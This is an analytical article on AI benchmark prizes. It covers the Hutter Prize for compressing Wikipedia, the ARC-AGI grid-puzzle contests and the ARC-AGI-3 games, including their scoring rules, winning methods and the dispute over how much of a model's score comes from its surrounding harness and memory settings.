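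A neural network can keep its learned parameters out of the package by starting almost empty and learning as it reads. It predicts a piece of text, encodes it, and then trains on it. The decompressor recovers that piece and repeats exactly the same training, so it ends up with the same parameters. Tommy He of Tufa Labs used this method in the program tufazip (He, 2026). Its network has 163 million parameters, but the package contains only a 4.33 MB starter model.

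The size of that starter is a compromise. According to Tom's Hardware's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*, a larger starter predicted better and cut the encoded text to 99.17 MB. Its extra parameters took up more space than the better predictions saved.

### The award, the limits and the record

The payout formula is

award = *Z* × (*L* − *S*) / *L*,

where *Z* is the €500,000 fund, *L* the previous record and *S* the new total size. In February 2024 Kaido Orav reduced the record from 114,156,155 bytes to 112,578,322. He had saved 1,577,833 bytes, or 1.38 per cent, and 1.38 per cent of the fund (before rounding) came to €6,911. An award doesn't reduce the fund, but an entrant must improve the record by at least 1 per cent to receive anything.

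Nobody beat the new baseline for nearly a year after Hutter enlarged the prize, so from January 2021 he relaxed the threshold by 5,000 bytes a day. Artemiy Margaritov then met the original threshold, but Hutter still counted the relaxation when calculating his award. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* page lists eight awards from 2006 to 2024, which total about €38,000.

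An entry may use up to 10 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of disk, but no graphics processor. It must finish within 70,000/*T* hours, where *T* is the machine's score on a standard speed test, which is about 49 hours on one of the organisers' computers. Hutter wants to reward ideas over spending, and he notes that some contestants have very little equipment. One of the most successful had no computer with a gigabyte of memory, and the nearest with half that was a 20-minute bicycle ride away.

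In June 2026 the prize page still listed fx2-cmix, by Orav and Byron Knoll, as the record holder. Their entry of September 2024 totalled 110,793,128 bytes and used 95 per cent of the permitted memory and 99 per cent of the time. It belongs to a family of programs that combine many small predictors. One predictor might look at the last few letters, another at the current word, and each gives a probability *p*ᵢ that the next bit is a 1. A common way to combine them, which Mahoney (2010), in *Data Compression Explained*, calls logistic mixing, is

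ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *w*₁ ln[*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] + *w*₂ ln[*p*₂/(1 − *p*₂)] + …

After each bit the program adjusts the weights *w* in favour of the predictors that did well. The main changes Orav and Knoll list in *fx2-cmix* include some language processing, a different treatment of the dictionary and a new order for the Wikipedia articles. Putting similar articles next to each other helps because the program can predict each one using vocabulary it has just learned from the one before.

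The *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, run by the programmer Matt Mahoney, uses the same file but has no prize money or hardware limits. The figures for the middle three programs in this comparison come from Tom's Hardware.

| Program | Total size | Hardware and compression time | Eligible for the Hutter Prize? |
|---|---|---|---|
| fx2-cmix | 110.8 MB | Ordinary processor, about 50 hours | Yes, €7,950 awarded |
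| NNCP 3.2 | 107.3 MB | One graphics processor, 67 hours | No |
| tufazip | 105.4 MB | Two data-centre graphics processors, 7.3 days | No |
| cmix-neif 2.0 | 89.35 MB | Four cores of a server processor, 49 hours | Unconfirmed |
| Chinchilla | About 140,000 MB | Not comparable | No |

An early version of tufazip ranked second on that benchmark in September 2026, but by 19 November the improved version ranked thirteenth. He says the twelve better results all came from programs that combine a neural network of the same type with hand-built predictors. If an entry the size of cmix-neif 2.0 met all the prize's conditions, it would earn about €97,000, more than twice what Hutter has paid out since 2006.

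### Does a smaller file mean a smarter program?

Hutter defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent needs to predict what will happen in order to act well, and better prediction is the same as better compression. In his example, somebody who recognises a thousand random-looking digits as the digits of π can replace them with a short program and also predict the next one.

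One text example removes twelve words from an encyclopedia passage about characters in web documents. Some of the gaps can be filled from word patterns alone, but others require grammar, counting or knowledge of the subject. Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, argues that ideal text compression would amount to passing the Turing test, because an ideal predictor could calculate how likely every possible reply in a conversation was and choose its own replies accordingly. Bowery (2020), in *Hutter Prize Goes Big*, adds that the Hutter Prize rewards each improvement, whereas the Turing test is pass-fail.

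Even if the argument about ideal compression is correct, a file 1 per cent smaller doesn't necessarily come from a program that understands 1 per cent more. About a quarter of enwik9 consists of tables, links and formatting codes, and a byte saved there earns as much as a byte saved by understanding an article's meaning. The rules also allow entrants to tune their programs to this one file, for example by finding a good order for its articles, which is no use with any other text.

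Hutter replies that the major gains will come from programs that learn regularities from the text, and that such programs will compress other texts well too. So far the gains that have won money on enwik9 have been between 1 and 1.6 per cent, mostly from refinements to earlier winners. *cmix-obias*, an entry prepared in 2026, is another refinement. Its developer made an existing program 76 per cent faster and used the time saved to run a larger neural network. This resembles the springs in Shieber's analogy, although better prediction in the same running time is a more useful by-product than a new way for a chatbot to change the subject.

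Hutter holds that a program that can reconstruct text as well as a human should count as having the same understanding. He cites estimates, based on Claude Shannon's work, that English contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character. The fx2-cmix record of 0.89 bits per character falls inside that range, yet the program can't answer a simple question about anything it has compressed. The comparison is rough, because the compressed text includes formatting codes, which are easier to predict than prose. But it suggests that a program can make up for a lack of understanding by keeping exact statistics on a billion characters, which no human reader can do.

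The best support for Hutter's view comes from outside his contest. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) cites research in which language models that compressed text better also tended to do better on other tasks. But that research didn't count the models' parameters toward the compressed size. Hutter's rule does, which puts Chinchilla last in the table above. Counting parameters excludes the most capable programs from a contest on a text of this size, but if they weren't counted, the score wouldn't distinguish good prediction from a stored copy of the text.

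Hutter acknowledges that a longer text would help. Chinchilla uses about 0.22 fewer bits per byte than fx2-cmix. If both continued to compress at their present rates, the text would have to be about 5 terabytes long for that saving to offset Chinchilla's 140 gigabytes of parameters. At the speed the prize now requires, a home computer would take about 28 years to compress that much text.

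## What has the ARC Prize rewarded since 2020?

The Hutter Prize penalises stored knowledge, because every byte of an entrant's program adds to the total size. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, built a similar penalty into a definition of intelligence. He objected that his field compared machines with people by their skill at particular tasks, such as board games. According to *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025), he argued that developers can produce such skill with enough data and computing. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills.

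Without its weighting terms, his formula is the average, over a range of tasks, of

skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are what the system already had built in for the task, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system could not have taken from its training examples. If two programs play chess equally well, the one that learned from a hundred games is more intelligent than the one that needed ten million. A program also scores lower if its builders put in chess knowledge, as Deep Blue's did.

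Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of the shortest programs that would perform the task, and nobody can compute those lengths in general. Alongside the definition, he published a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI-1), which gives every entrant the same few examples and requires very little prior knowledge. The score is the percentage of correct answers, with no deduction for the knowledge and practice an entrant brings.

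### One puzzle, from examples to answer

Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then receives a new first grid and must produce the second. Grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. Under the current rules, the solver gets two guesses, and every cell must be right for a guess to count.

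In a puzzle from the public training set, every input is a 3 × 3 grid and every output is 9 × 9. The test input, shown on the left, follows five examples. Each # is a coloured cell, and the gaps in the answer are only for readability.

```
# . #        # . #   . . .   # . #
# . #        # . #   . . .   # . #
# # .        # # .   . . .   # # .
```

             # . #   . . .   # . #
             # . #   . . .   # . #
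             # # .   . . .   # # .

             # . #   # . #   . . .
             # . #   # . #   . . .
             # # .   # # .   . . .
```

A person might first notice that the output has room for nine copies of the input. In the examples, a copy appears in each place that corresponds to a coloured cell in the input, and the other places are empty, so the whole output repeats the input's pattern. Applying the same rule to the test input gives the answer.

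Solving an ARC puzzle takes some counting and a sense of shape. Both are part of what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic concepts that children typically have by the age of four. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge. Each has a different rule, so entrants should not be able to prepare answers in advance. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent.

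### Search, 2020 to 2023

The first contest, on Kaggle in 2020, offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20 per cent of 100 private puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's report on its newest benchmark, calls the winning method brute-force program search. In this method, the programmer writes a library of grid operations, such as rotating, cropping or recolouring. The computer tries combinations of them, keeps any that turn every example input into its output, and applies those to the test input.

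The puzzle above suits this method because three operations can solve it. One enlarges each cell of the input to a 3 × 3 block, another lays out nine copies of the input, and the third keeps only the cells that are coloured in both results. A program can find that combination by chance, without detecting that the picture repeats itself. A library of 100 operations gives a million chains of three, which a computer can check, but a trillion chains of six.

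*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49 per cent of the private puzzles were solved by at least one 2020 entry, mostly by variations on such a search. It concludes that computing power might be enough to solve nearly half the set without the kind of reasoning the puzzles were meant to measure. That is a fair worry, although the 49 per cent combines the successes of hundreds of teams, and no single program came close to it.

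Lab42, a Swiss AI laboratory, held two further contests, the ARCathons of 2022 and 2023, each with $100,000 in prizes. Search remained the dominant method, and by early 2024 the record score was still about 34 per cent. Developers had meanwhile scaled up basic language models more than 10,000-fold, with little effect on their ARC scores. This was good evidence for Chollet's view that scale alone did not give models the ability to handle new puzzles.

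### Test-time training, 2024

Chollet and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, launched ARC Prize in 2024 with $1.1 million in prizes, including a grand prize for scoring 85 per cent. The contest drew 1,430 teams. The winning team, the ARChitects, scored 53.5 per cent and received $25,000, while the runner-up scored 40 per cent, according to ARC Prize.

The winners relied on test-time training, which means adjusting a model's weights on the examples of a puzzle while solving that puzzle. It typically goes like this:

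1. **Train in advance.** The team trains a language model on a large number of grid puzzles so that it knows the format and the common kinds of rule.
2. **Make practice problems.** Given a new puzzle with five examples, the program hides the output of one and treats the other four as the examples. Doing this with each in turn gives five problems whose answers it knows.
3. **Multiply them.** Rotating or reflecting all the grids in a problem gives eight versions of each, or 40 in all, and swapping colours gives many more.
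4. **Adjust the weights.** The program trains the model briefly on these problems.
5. **Answer.** The model solves the real test input in several rotated and recoloured versions. The program turns the answers back and submits the two that the model supports most strongly.

It then discards the adjustment and moves on to the next puzzle.

None of this uses a hidden answer, and Chollet wanted to see learning from a handful of examples. But people chose the rotations and colour swaps because they knew that ARC's rules still hold after these changes. Chollet's formula treats that knowledge as a prior, but the contest did not penalise it. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) acknowledges that Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman were using test-time training on ARC by 2023, so the contest popularised the method but did not prompt its invention.

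### Harder grids, 2025

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but combines several rules in a single puzzle. In one, the solver has to crop the input to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape. In others, the solver has to work through the steps in order because each depends on the result of the one before.

Existing programs did very badly on ARC-AGI-2. The 2020 winner fell from 17 per cent on a second hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles to 1.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, the ARChitects' program from 56 to 2.5, and OpenAI's o3 model, on its medium setting, from 53 to 3. Chollet and colleagues treat any score under 5 per cent as noise.

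In a study to check that people could do better than machines on ARC-AGI-2, 407 members of the public were paid at least $115 a session plus $5 for each puzzle solved. Each puzzle in the final evaluation sets was solved by at least two people. This is the basis for describing ARC-AGI-2 as fully solvable by humans, but it doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100 per cent. People succeeded in 66 per cent of their attempts, below the 85 per cent that the grand prize required of a machine. Patient people would probably do better, because an attempt was counted whenever someone looked at a puzzle for more than five seconds, and the $5 reward encouraged participants to skip the hard ones.

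The 2025 winners were Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of NVIDIA, competing as NVARC. They scored 24 per cent on the private puzzles at a computing cost of $0.20 per puzzle. The ARChitects came second with 16.5 per cent. NVARC built on the ARChitects' 2024 program and added many artificial puzzles for training. NVIDIA stresses that the model, with 4 billion parameters, beat far larger and more expensive ones. But some larger models did better, and the artificial puzzles gave NVARC's model a lot of extra experience, which would count against it under Chollet's formula.

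### The refinement loop

*ARC Prize 2025* names the "refinement loop" as the theme of that year. In its most literal form, a language model writes programs and a checker corrects them:

1. The model studies the examples and proposes several candidate rules, as Python code or as instructions in plain English.
2. The software applies each candidate to the example inputs.
3. It compares the results with the true outputs and notes the errors.
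4. The model receives the better candidates with their errors and revises them.
5. The loop continues until a candidate reproduces every example or the budget runs out. The surviving candidate then produces the answer to the test input.

Solvers can check a candidate solution against the examples, which most problems outside the contest don't provide. This check is incomplete, because a candidate can fit three examples for the wrong reason and fail on the fourth grid.

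Poetiq, an AI company, added a refinement loop to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31 to 54 per cent and its cost from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle. ARC Prize also counts test-time training as a refinement loop, because it corrects a model's weights against the examples. Under that definition, the term covers nearly every successful entry.

The top paper award in 2025 went to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for a network with only 7 million parameters that revises its own answer in up to 16 rounds. Third place went to Isaac Liao and Andrew Gu for CompressARC, which applies the idea behind the Hutter Prize to one puzzle at a time. It starts with random weights, uses no other puzzles, and looks for the shortest description of the puzzle's grids, on the assumption that a short description will contain the rule.

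### Three tracks in 2026

For 2026, ARC Prize divided $2 million among a track for ARC-AGI-2, a track for the game-like environments of ARC-AGI-3, and a paper prize. In March it offered $425,000 for the top score on ARC-AGI-2, but by June it had reduced the award for first place to $75,000. The track's $275,000 grand prize now goes to the best write-up, which judges score from 0 to 5 on each of six criteria. Another $150,000 is reserved for the first entry to reach 85 per cent.

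Adding up the June terms for ARC-AGI-2 and the published terms for the other tracks gives a fair picture of what the sponsor now wants:

| What earns the money | Amount available |
|---|---|
| Reaching 85% on ARC-AGI-2 or 100% on ARC-AGI-3 | $850,000 |
| The best papers and write-ups | $725,000 |
| Ranking high, including at the two milestones | $425,000 |

According to ARC Prize's *Paper Prize* rules, a paper must come with working code, but the code need not score well.

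The milestones reward entrants in the ARC-AGI-3 track who publish their programs while the contest is still running. The first, on 30 June, paid $37,500 to three entries:

- Tufa Labs won $25,000 with "The Duck", in which a language model explores each game by writing and running Python code.
- Reki won $10,000 with a model that looks at pictures of the board and chooses the next one to four moves.
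- Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad won $2,500 with "forge", a configurable version of the same approach. His best run switched off all of the added features.

All three relied on open-weight models from large companies. The Duck used Alibaba's Qwen, and the other two used Google's Gemma. The second milestone, with the same prize amounts, was on 30 September, and ARC Prize scheduled the final results for 4 December.

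One of this year's entrants has provisionally beaten the 2025 winning score on ARC-AGI-2. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a search program with no neural network. Combined with NVARC's published solution, it scored 31.53 per cent on the contest's running leaderboard. That leaderboard uses a different hidden set from the final ranking, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from AlexNot and how much from the change of puzzles.

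### No internet, $50 and published code

Entrants submit a program that runs on Kaggle's machines with no internet connection. This keeps the final puzzles secret and rules out GPT, Claude and any other model that runs only on its developer's servers.

The second condition is a budget of $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents a puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. The limit favours small models and quick searches. It covers only the run, so a team can spend as much as it likes beforehand on training and artificial puzzles, which gives entrants with good hardware an advantage.

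The third condition, publication, decided the 2024 result. A team called MindsAI, which included Cole and Osman, had the highest score, 55.5 per cent, but was ineligible because it did not release its program. First prize went to the ARChitects, who had solved about two fewer of the 100 puzzles. A team that expects its method to be worth more than $25,000 has a reason to keep it secret. MindsAI did publish in 2025, when it came third. The 2026 rules require entrants to publish before they receive their official private scores, so they can no longer wait for the result before deciding whether to publish.

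The 2024 contest lost its best program because it required publication, but later entries suggest that the requirement was worthwhile. NVARC could build on the ARChitects' work, and Case and Danger could build on NVARC's. A rising winning score therefore partly reflects how much entrants have been able to borrow from one another.

### What commercial models scored

For most of 2024 the restrictions seemed to make little difference. ARC Prize kept a second leaderboard that allowed internet access and about 1,000 times as much computing, and to its surprise the scores there stayed close to the contest's (ARC Prize, 2024). In December, OpenAI's preview of o3 scored 76 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, and 88 per cent with more computing. The higher-scoring run cost an estimated $20,000 a puzzle, enough for 400 complete runs under the later $50 limit.

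| System | Puzzles | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARChitects, 2024 winner | ARC-AGI-1, private | 53.5% | Within contest limit |
| o3 preview, December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 76% / 88% | $200 / $20,000 |
| NVARC, 2025 winner | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24% | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop, December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 54% | $31 |
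| GPT-5.2 with Poetiq's loop, December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, public | 75% | Under $8 |

The semi-private puzzles are a separate hidden set for testing commercial models. The 2025 figures for Claude and Gemini come from ARC Prize (2025), and the last row comes from The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). By July 2026 commercial models had scored above 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

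The grand prize for scoring 85 per cent went unclaimed in both 2024 and 2025, by which time it had grown to $700,000. This showed that nobody had reached 85 per cent with a published program within the contests' cost limits. Within weeks of the 2024 contest, however, the unclaimed prize was no longer a reliable sign of what machines could do on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize now regards the remaining gap in accuracy as mainly an engineering problem, and thinks that only the gap in efficiency requires new scientific ideas.

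Commercial models' scores may partly reflect ARC material in their training data. While testing Gemini 3, ARC Prize noticed that the model used ARC's colour numbering correctly without being told that the grids came from ARC, so its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material. ARC Prize believes this helps the model solve the tasks but cannot tell how much.

### Fluid reasoning, or practice with grids?

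ARC Prize says the puzzles measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on what one already knows. Several small models trained only on such puzzles, with no general text at all, have scored surprisingly well:

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Jolicoeur-Martineau's network | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
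| Vakde's transformer | "Small" | 44% | 7% |
| Cognizant's transformer | 75 million | 76% | 17% |

*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes how Vakde trained a network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The last row comes from *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), a report by the technology company Cognizant on its own model. Because Cognizant was reporting its own result and used the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which have generally proved easier than the private ones, its score should not be compared directly with the ARChitects' 53.5 per cent.

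CompressARC is the best evidence in favour of ARC Prize's claim. It trains only on the puzzle it is solving, so its 20 per cent score must come from working out rules from a few examples, helped by whatever its designers built into the network. A score from a model trained on internet text is less clear evidence, because it may also reflect knowledge the model gained in training.

Cognizant's model is harder to interpret. Its designers gave every cell coordinates to encode which cells are above and beside one another. They trained the model on recoloured, rotated, reflected and enlarged versions of the puzzles, and added checks that reject answers of an implausible size. It can only fill in grids. People therefore did much of the reasoning about what ARC puzzles have in common, and Chollet's formula would deduct that reasoning as a prior. The model's score also fell from 76 per cent to 17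 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, which suggests that it is much better at applying one familiar kind of rule at a time than at combining several.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class. *PotARCin* (2026) questions, more narrowly, whether a solver that produces the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse on closely related grids. A person who understood the copying puzzle could apply it to a 4 × 4 input without further examples, but ARC's scoring does not test this.

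Chollet's definition may be too narrow. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficiency in acquiring skills is one manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. Case and Danger claim only that the original puzzles were meant to detect the bare minimum of fluid intelligence. The results fit that reading better than any claim about general intelligence. A good score within the contest's cost limits shows that a system can cheaply infer many grid rules from a few examples, but we would need a different kind of problem to test whether the ability extends further.

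ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles of the two earlier benchmarks with games to explore. The Decoder described the earlier benchmarks as effectively saturated by then, yet every leading model scored below 1 per cent on the new one. What the models had learned from the grids carried over poorly at first, though the games also require exploration and memory, which the grids never tested.

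## Does an ARC-AGI-3 score belong to the model or to the software around it?

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours, makes a move and sees what has changed. The possible moves are five keys, an undo and a click on a chosen cell, though some games allow only a few of these. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The designers also left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They named each game with a four-character code, such as ls20, so that the name gives no clues.

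Each game has several levels. The first is a tutorial, easy enough that random moves occasionally complete it (in the game ls20, the chance is 1 in 355). Later levels combine what the player has learned so far, and random play should almost never complete them. According to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, the developers also checked that each game was new. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions.

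A model receives each grid as text. A short prompt states that the model is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn. The model receives no description of how ARC Prize will score it.

### Points for saving moves

The score depends on how many moves a player needs, compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of moves the model made, the level earns

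*S* = (*h* / *a*)².

If the baseline is 10 moves and the model takes 20, it earns (10/20)², or 25 per cent. If it takes 100, it earns 1 per cent. Only moves in the game count, so the time a model spends thinking before each one doesn't affect its score.

At launch in March 2026, a level could earn no more than 100 per cent. ARC Prize's revision of 20 April allows up to 115 per cent for beating the baseline. (The revised formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132 per cent, but the accompanying text gives 115. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) also applies the cap after squaring.)

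Later levels count for more. In a game with *n* levels, the score is

*E* = (1·*S*₁ + 2·*S*₂ + … + *n*·*S*ₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*),

with zero for any level the model doesn't finish. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished, so a model that completes three levels out of five gets at most 6/15, or 40 per cent, however fast it plays. The final score is the average over all the games.

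The 100-move example is hypothetical, because ARC Prize saves money by stopping a run at about five times the human number of moves. The model would be stopped at 50 moves and score zero, whereas finishing on the 50th move would score 4 per cent. ARC Prize calls the effect of this limit negligible. That is true of the score for the level itself, but a model stopped on the first level never reaches the others. If it needed 60 moves for the first level and then matched the human baseline on the other four, it would score over 93 per cent without the limit and zero with it. Such recoveries are presumably rare, although a slow start followed by fast learning is close to what the games are meant to detect.

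### Which humans set the baseline?

ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that at launch the baseline was the second-best result of the ten. The April revision uses the "upper median" of the people who finished the level, which is the third-best result if four or five people finished.

This choice has a large effect. Suppose five people finish a level in 8, 10, 14, 18 and 30 moves, and a model finishes it in 20.

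| Baseline | Human moves | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Best player | 8 | 16% |
| Second-best (March rule) | 10 | 25% |
| Upper median (April rule) | 14 | 49% |
| Slowest player to finish | 30 | Full marks |

Because the score depends on the square of the baseline, doubling the baseline quadruples any score below the cap. Between the two versions, the published score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25 to 0.50 per cent, but the score for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26 to 0.20 per cent. An easier baseline can't explain a fall, so something else about the measurement must have changed too.

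Each level's baseline is based only on people who completed it. As with ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve every game means only that at least two people completed each one. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from the official logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent.

### March: scores below 1 per cent

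At launch no leading model reached 1 per cent. Newer models did no better in May, when GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. A model that finished every level within the limit would score at least about 4 per cent, so slow play alone can't explain these scores, and the models must have failed to finish most levels.

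ARC Prize described these official tests as using no harness, though some program still had to send the model each grid and decide how much of the past to include. ARC Prize wanted to exclude software written with the games in mind, because a high score with such software might reflect the programmer's intelligence. To show how easily this can happen, it published a program that scores 100 per cent on all 25 public games by replaying human moves.

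It also cited an experiment by researchers at Duke University, who built a harness that let a model run Python code to search and process its record of past moves. They developed the harness on three games and tested it on the other public games. With it, Opus 4.6's score rose from zero to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game, TR87, but stayed at zero on another, BP35.

TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked on (ls20, ft09 and vc33), although The Decoder described it as a known game. The 97.1 per cent on TR87 is therefore evidence that the harness sometimes carried over to unseen games, contrary to ARC Prize's conclusion that such gains don't. The result for BP35 shows that it did so unreliably.

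ARC Prize's conclusion that models have no trouble reading the grids doesn't follow from the result either, because a model that can run Python can use it to find shapes it would miss when reading a grid as 4,096 numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues, contrary to ARC Prize, that perception matters more than planning in these games.

### July: what the model was allowed to remember

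GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's next model, scored 7.8 per cent on the official test. OpenAI found this puzzling, because the same model had completed Pokémon FireRed and solved open problems in mathematics. Bigio and Sanders looked at its attempts and found two problems with the official software.

After every move, the software deleted the private reasoning the model had produced before replying. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record holds only about 42 grids. People need around 50 moves for the sixth level of vc33, so a model that took as many moves would lose the record of the start of the level before finishing it.

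OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarises a conversation when it gets too long, whereas the official software cuts off the beginning. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

That is the tripling in OpenAI's title. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* made the gain look fivefold by comparing the 38.3 per cent with the official 7.8. It also compared the 38.3 with the 30.2 per cent that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just scored. But the 7.8 and 30.2 come from the hidden, semi-private games, while the 38.3 comes from the public ones.

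With the official software, Sol's score on the semi-private games was only 59 per cent of its score on the public ones. If the same ratio held with OpenAI's settings, its score of 38.3 would fall to about 22, well below Opus 5's. This estimate is rough, but it leaves OpenAI's claim to have overtaken Opus 5 unproven. ARC Prize describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones in its technical report, but as harder in the testing policy it had online in November.

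### September: one model, two scores

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's methods for retaining reasoning and summarising old conversation.

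| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With more reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves, so the runs cost less. The extra reasoning also made a large difference with the Standard harness but hardly any with the adapter, probably because a model that has to work out the game afresh each turn benefits more from thinking hard.

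The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. If that setting turned off private reasoning, the adapter had none to retain, so most of the improvement in that run must have come from a better record of the game so far, a fairly ordinary kind of memory.

The figure that spread was 99.9 per cent against Sol's 7.8. The Next Web admits that its own early coverage made this comparison, which changes the model and the software at once. We can split the difference of 92 points into two steps:

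- from Sol to Astra with the Standard harness: 62.7 − 7.8 = 54.9 points;
- from the Standard harness to the adapter with Astra: 99.9 − 62.7 = 37.2 points.

How the gain divides between the model and the software depends on which we change first. If we change the software first and assume that Sol would score about 38 per cent on the semi-private games with OpenAI's settings, the software accounts for about 30 points and the model for about 62. In either order, the newer model accounts for more of the gain than the software, so the headline in The Next Web is only partly right.

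A score of 99.9 per cent leaves almost no room for improvement, so later results are of interest mainly when they come from other models. By November, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* also listed adapter runs for GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Next Web reported that NVIDIA had built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* warns that ARC-AGI-3 results from outside developers are normally self-reported scores on public games. If NVIDIA's result is one of these, it can't be compared with Opus 5's official score of 30.2 per cent.

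### Which settings are fair?

OpenAI argues that a test should use a model as customers use it. Its models learn during training to work with retained reasoning and summaries, so removing these tests the models under unfamiliar conditions. The comparison with human testers also supports OpenAI's case, since they could remember their earlier reasoning after each move.

ARC Prize replied in July that it used one standard set-up, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. That aim is reasonable, but the same software can suit one company's models better than another's. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it did, Sol and Opus 5 were not tested on equal terms, even though the procedure was the same.

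In Chollet's view, a harness is off limits if it was made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of the benchmark's format. He accepted general settings if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. He recognised that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but he could accept this if testers reported the settings and the cost. The Decoder took this as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

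His distinction works well in clear cases. Software that replays human moves contains the answers, while a summary of an earlier conversation contains only the model's earlier inputs and reasoning. The distinction will be harder to apply if companies start using ARC-AGI-3 results to improve their general memory features. A feature could then be available to every customer and still be partly designed for the test. ARC Prize can't easily check for this, because outsiders can't see the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

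A model can also improve its own harness. In experiments on the public games, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* let models revise their memory as they went, and in a fuller version their tools and skills as well. The revisions brought clear benefits. ARC Prize objected that harnesses may contain human ingenuity, but this objection is much weaker when the model does the revising.

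Since September, ARC Prize has reported the two kinds of score separately, on the grounds that they measure different things. The Standard score shows how well a model plays when it has to decide what to write down and loses the rest, so it partly measures note-taking, which many users will never need from a model. The adapter score shows how well the model plays with the memory features its maker sells alongside it. The Next Web objects that the product on sale is a model, not the assembled system that scored 99.9 per cent. But it also says that any developer can call the same features, so a customer can buy both. The adapter score is therefore more useful for choosing a product, provided that rival products are also tested with their own memory features.

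### Slow play and failure

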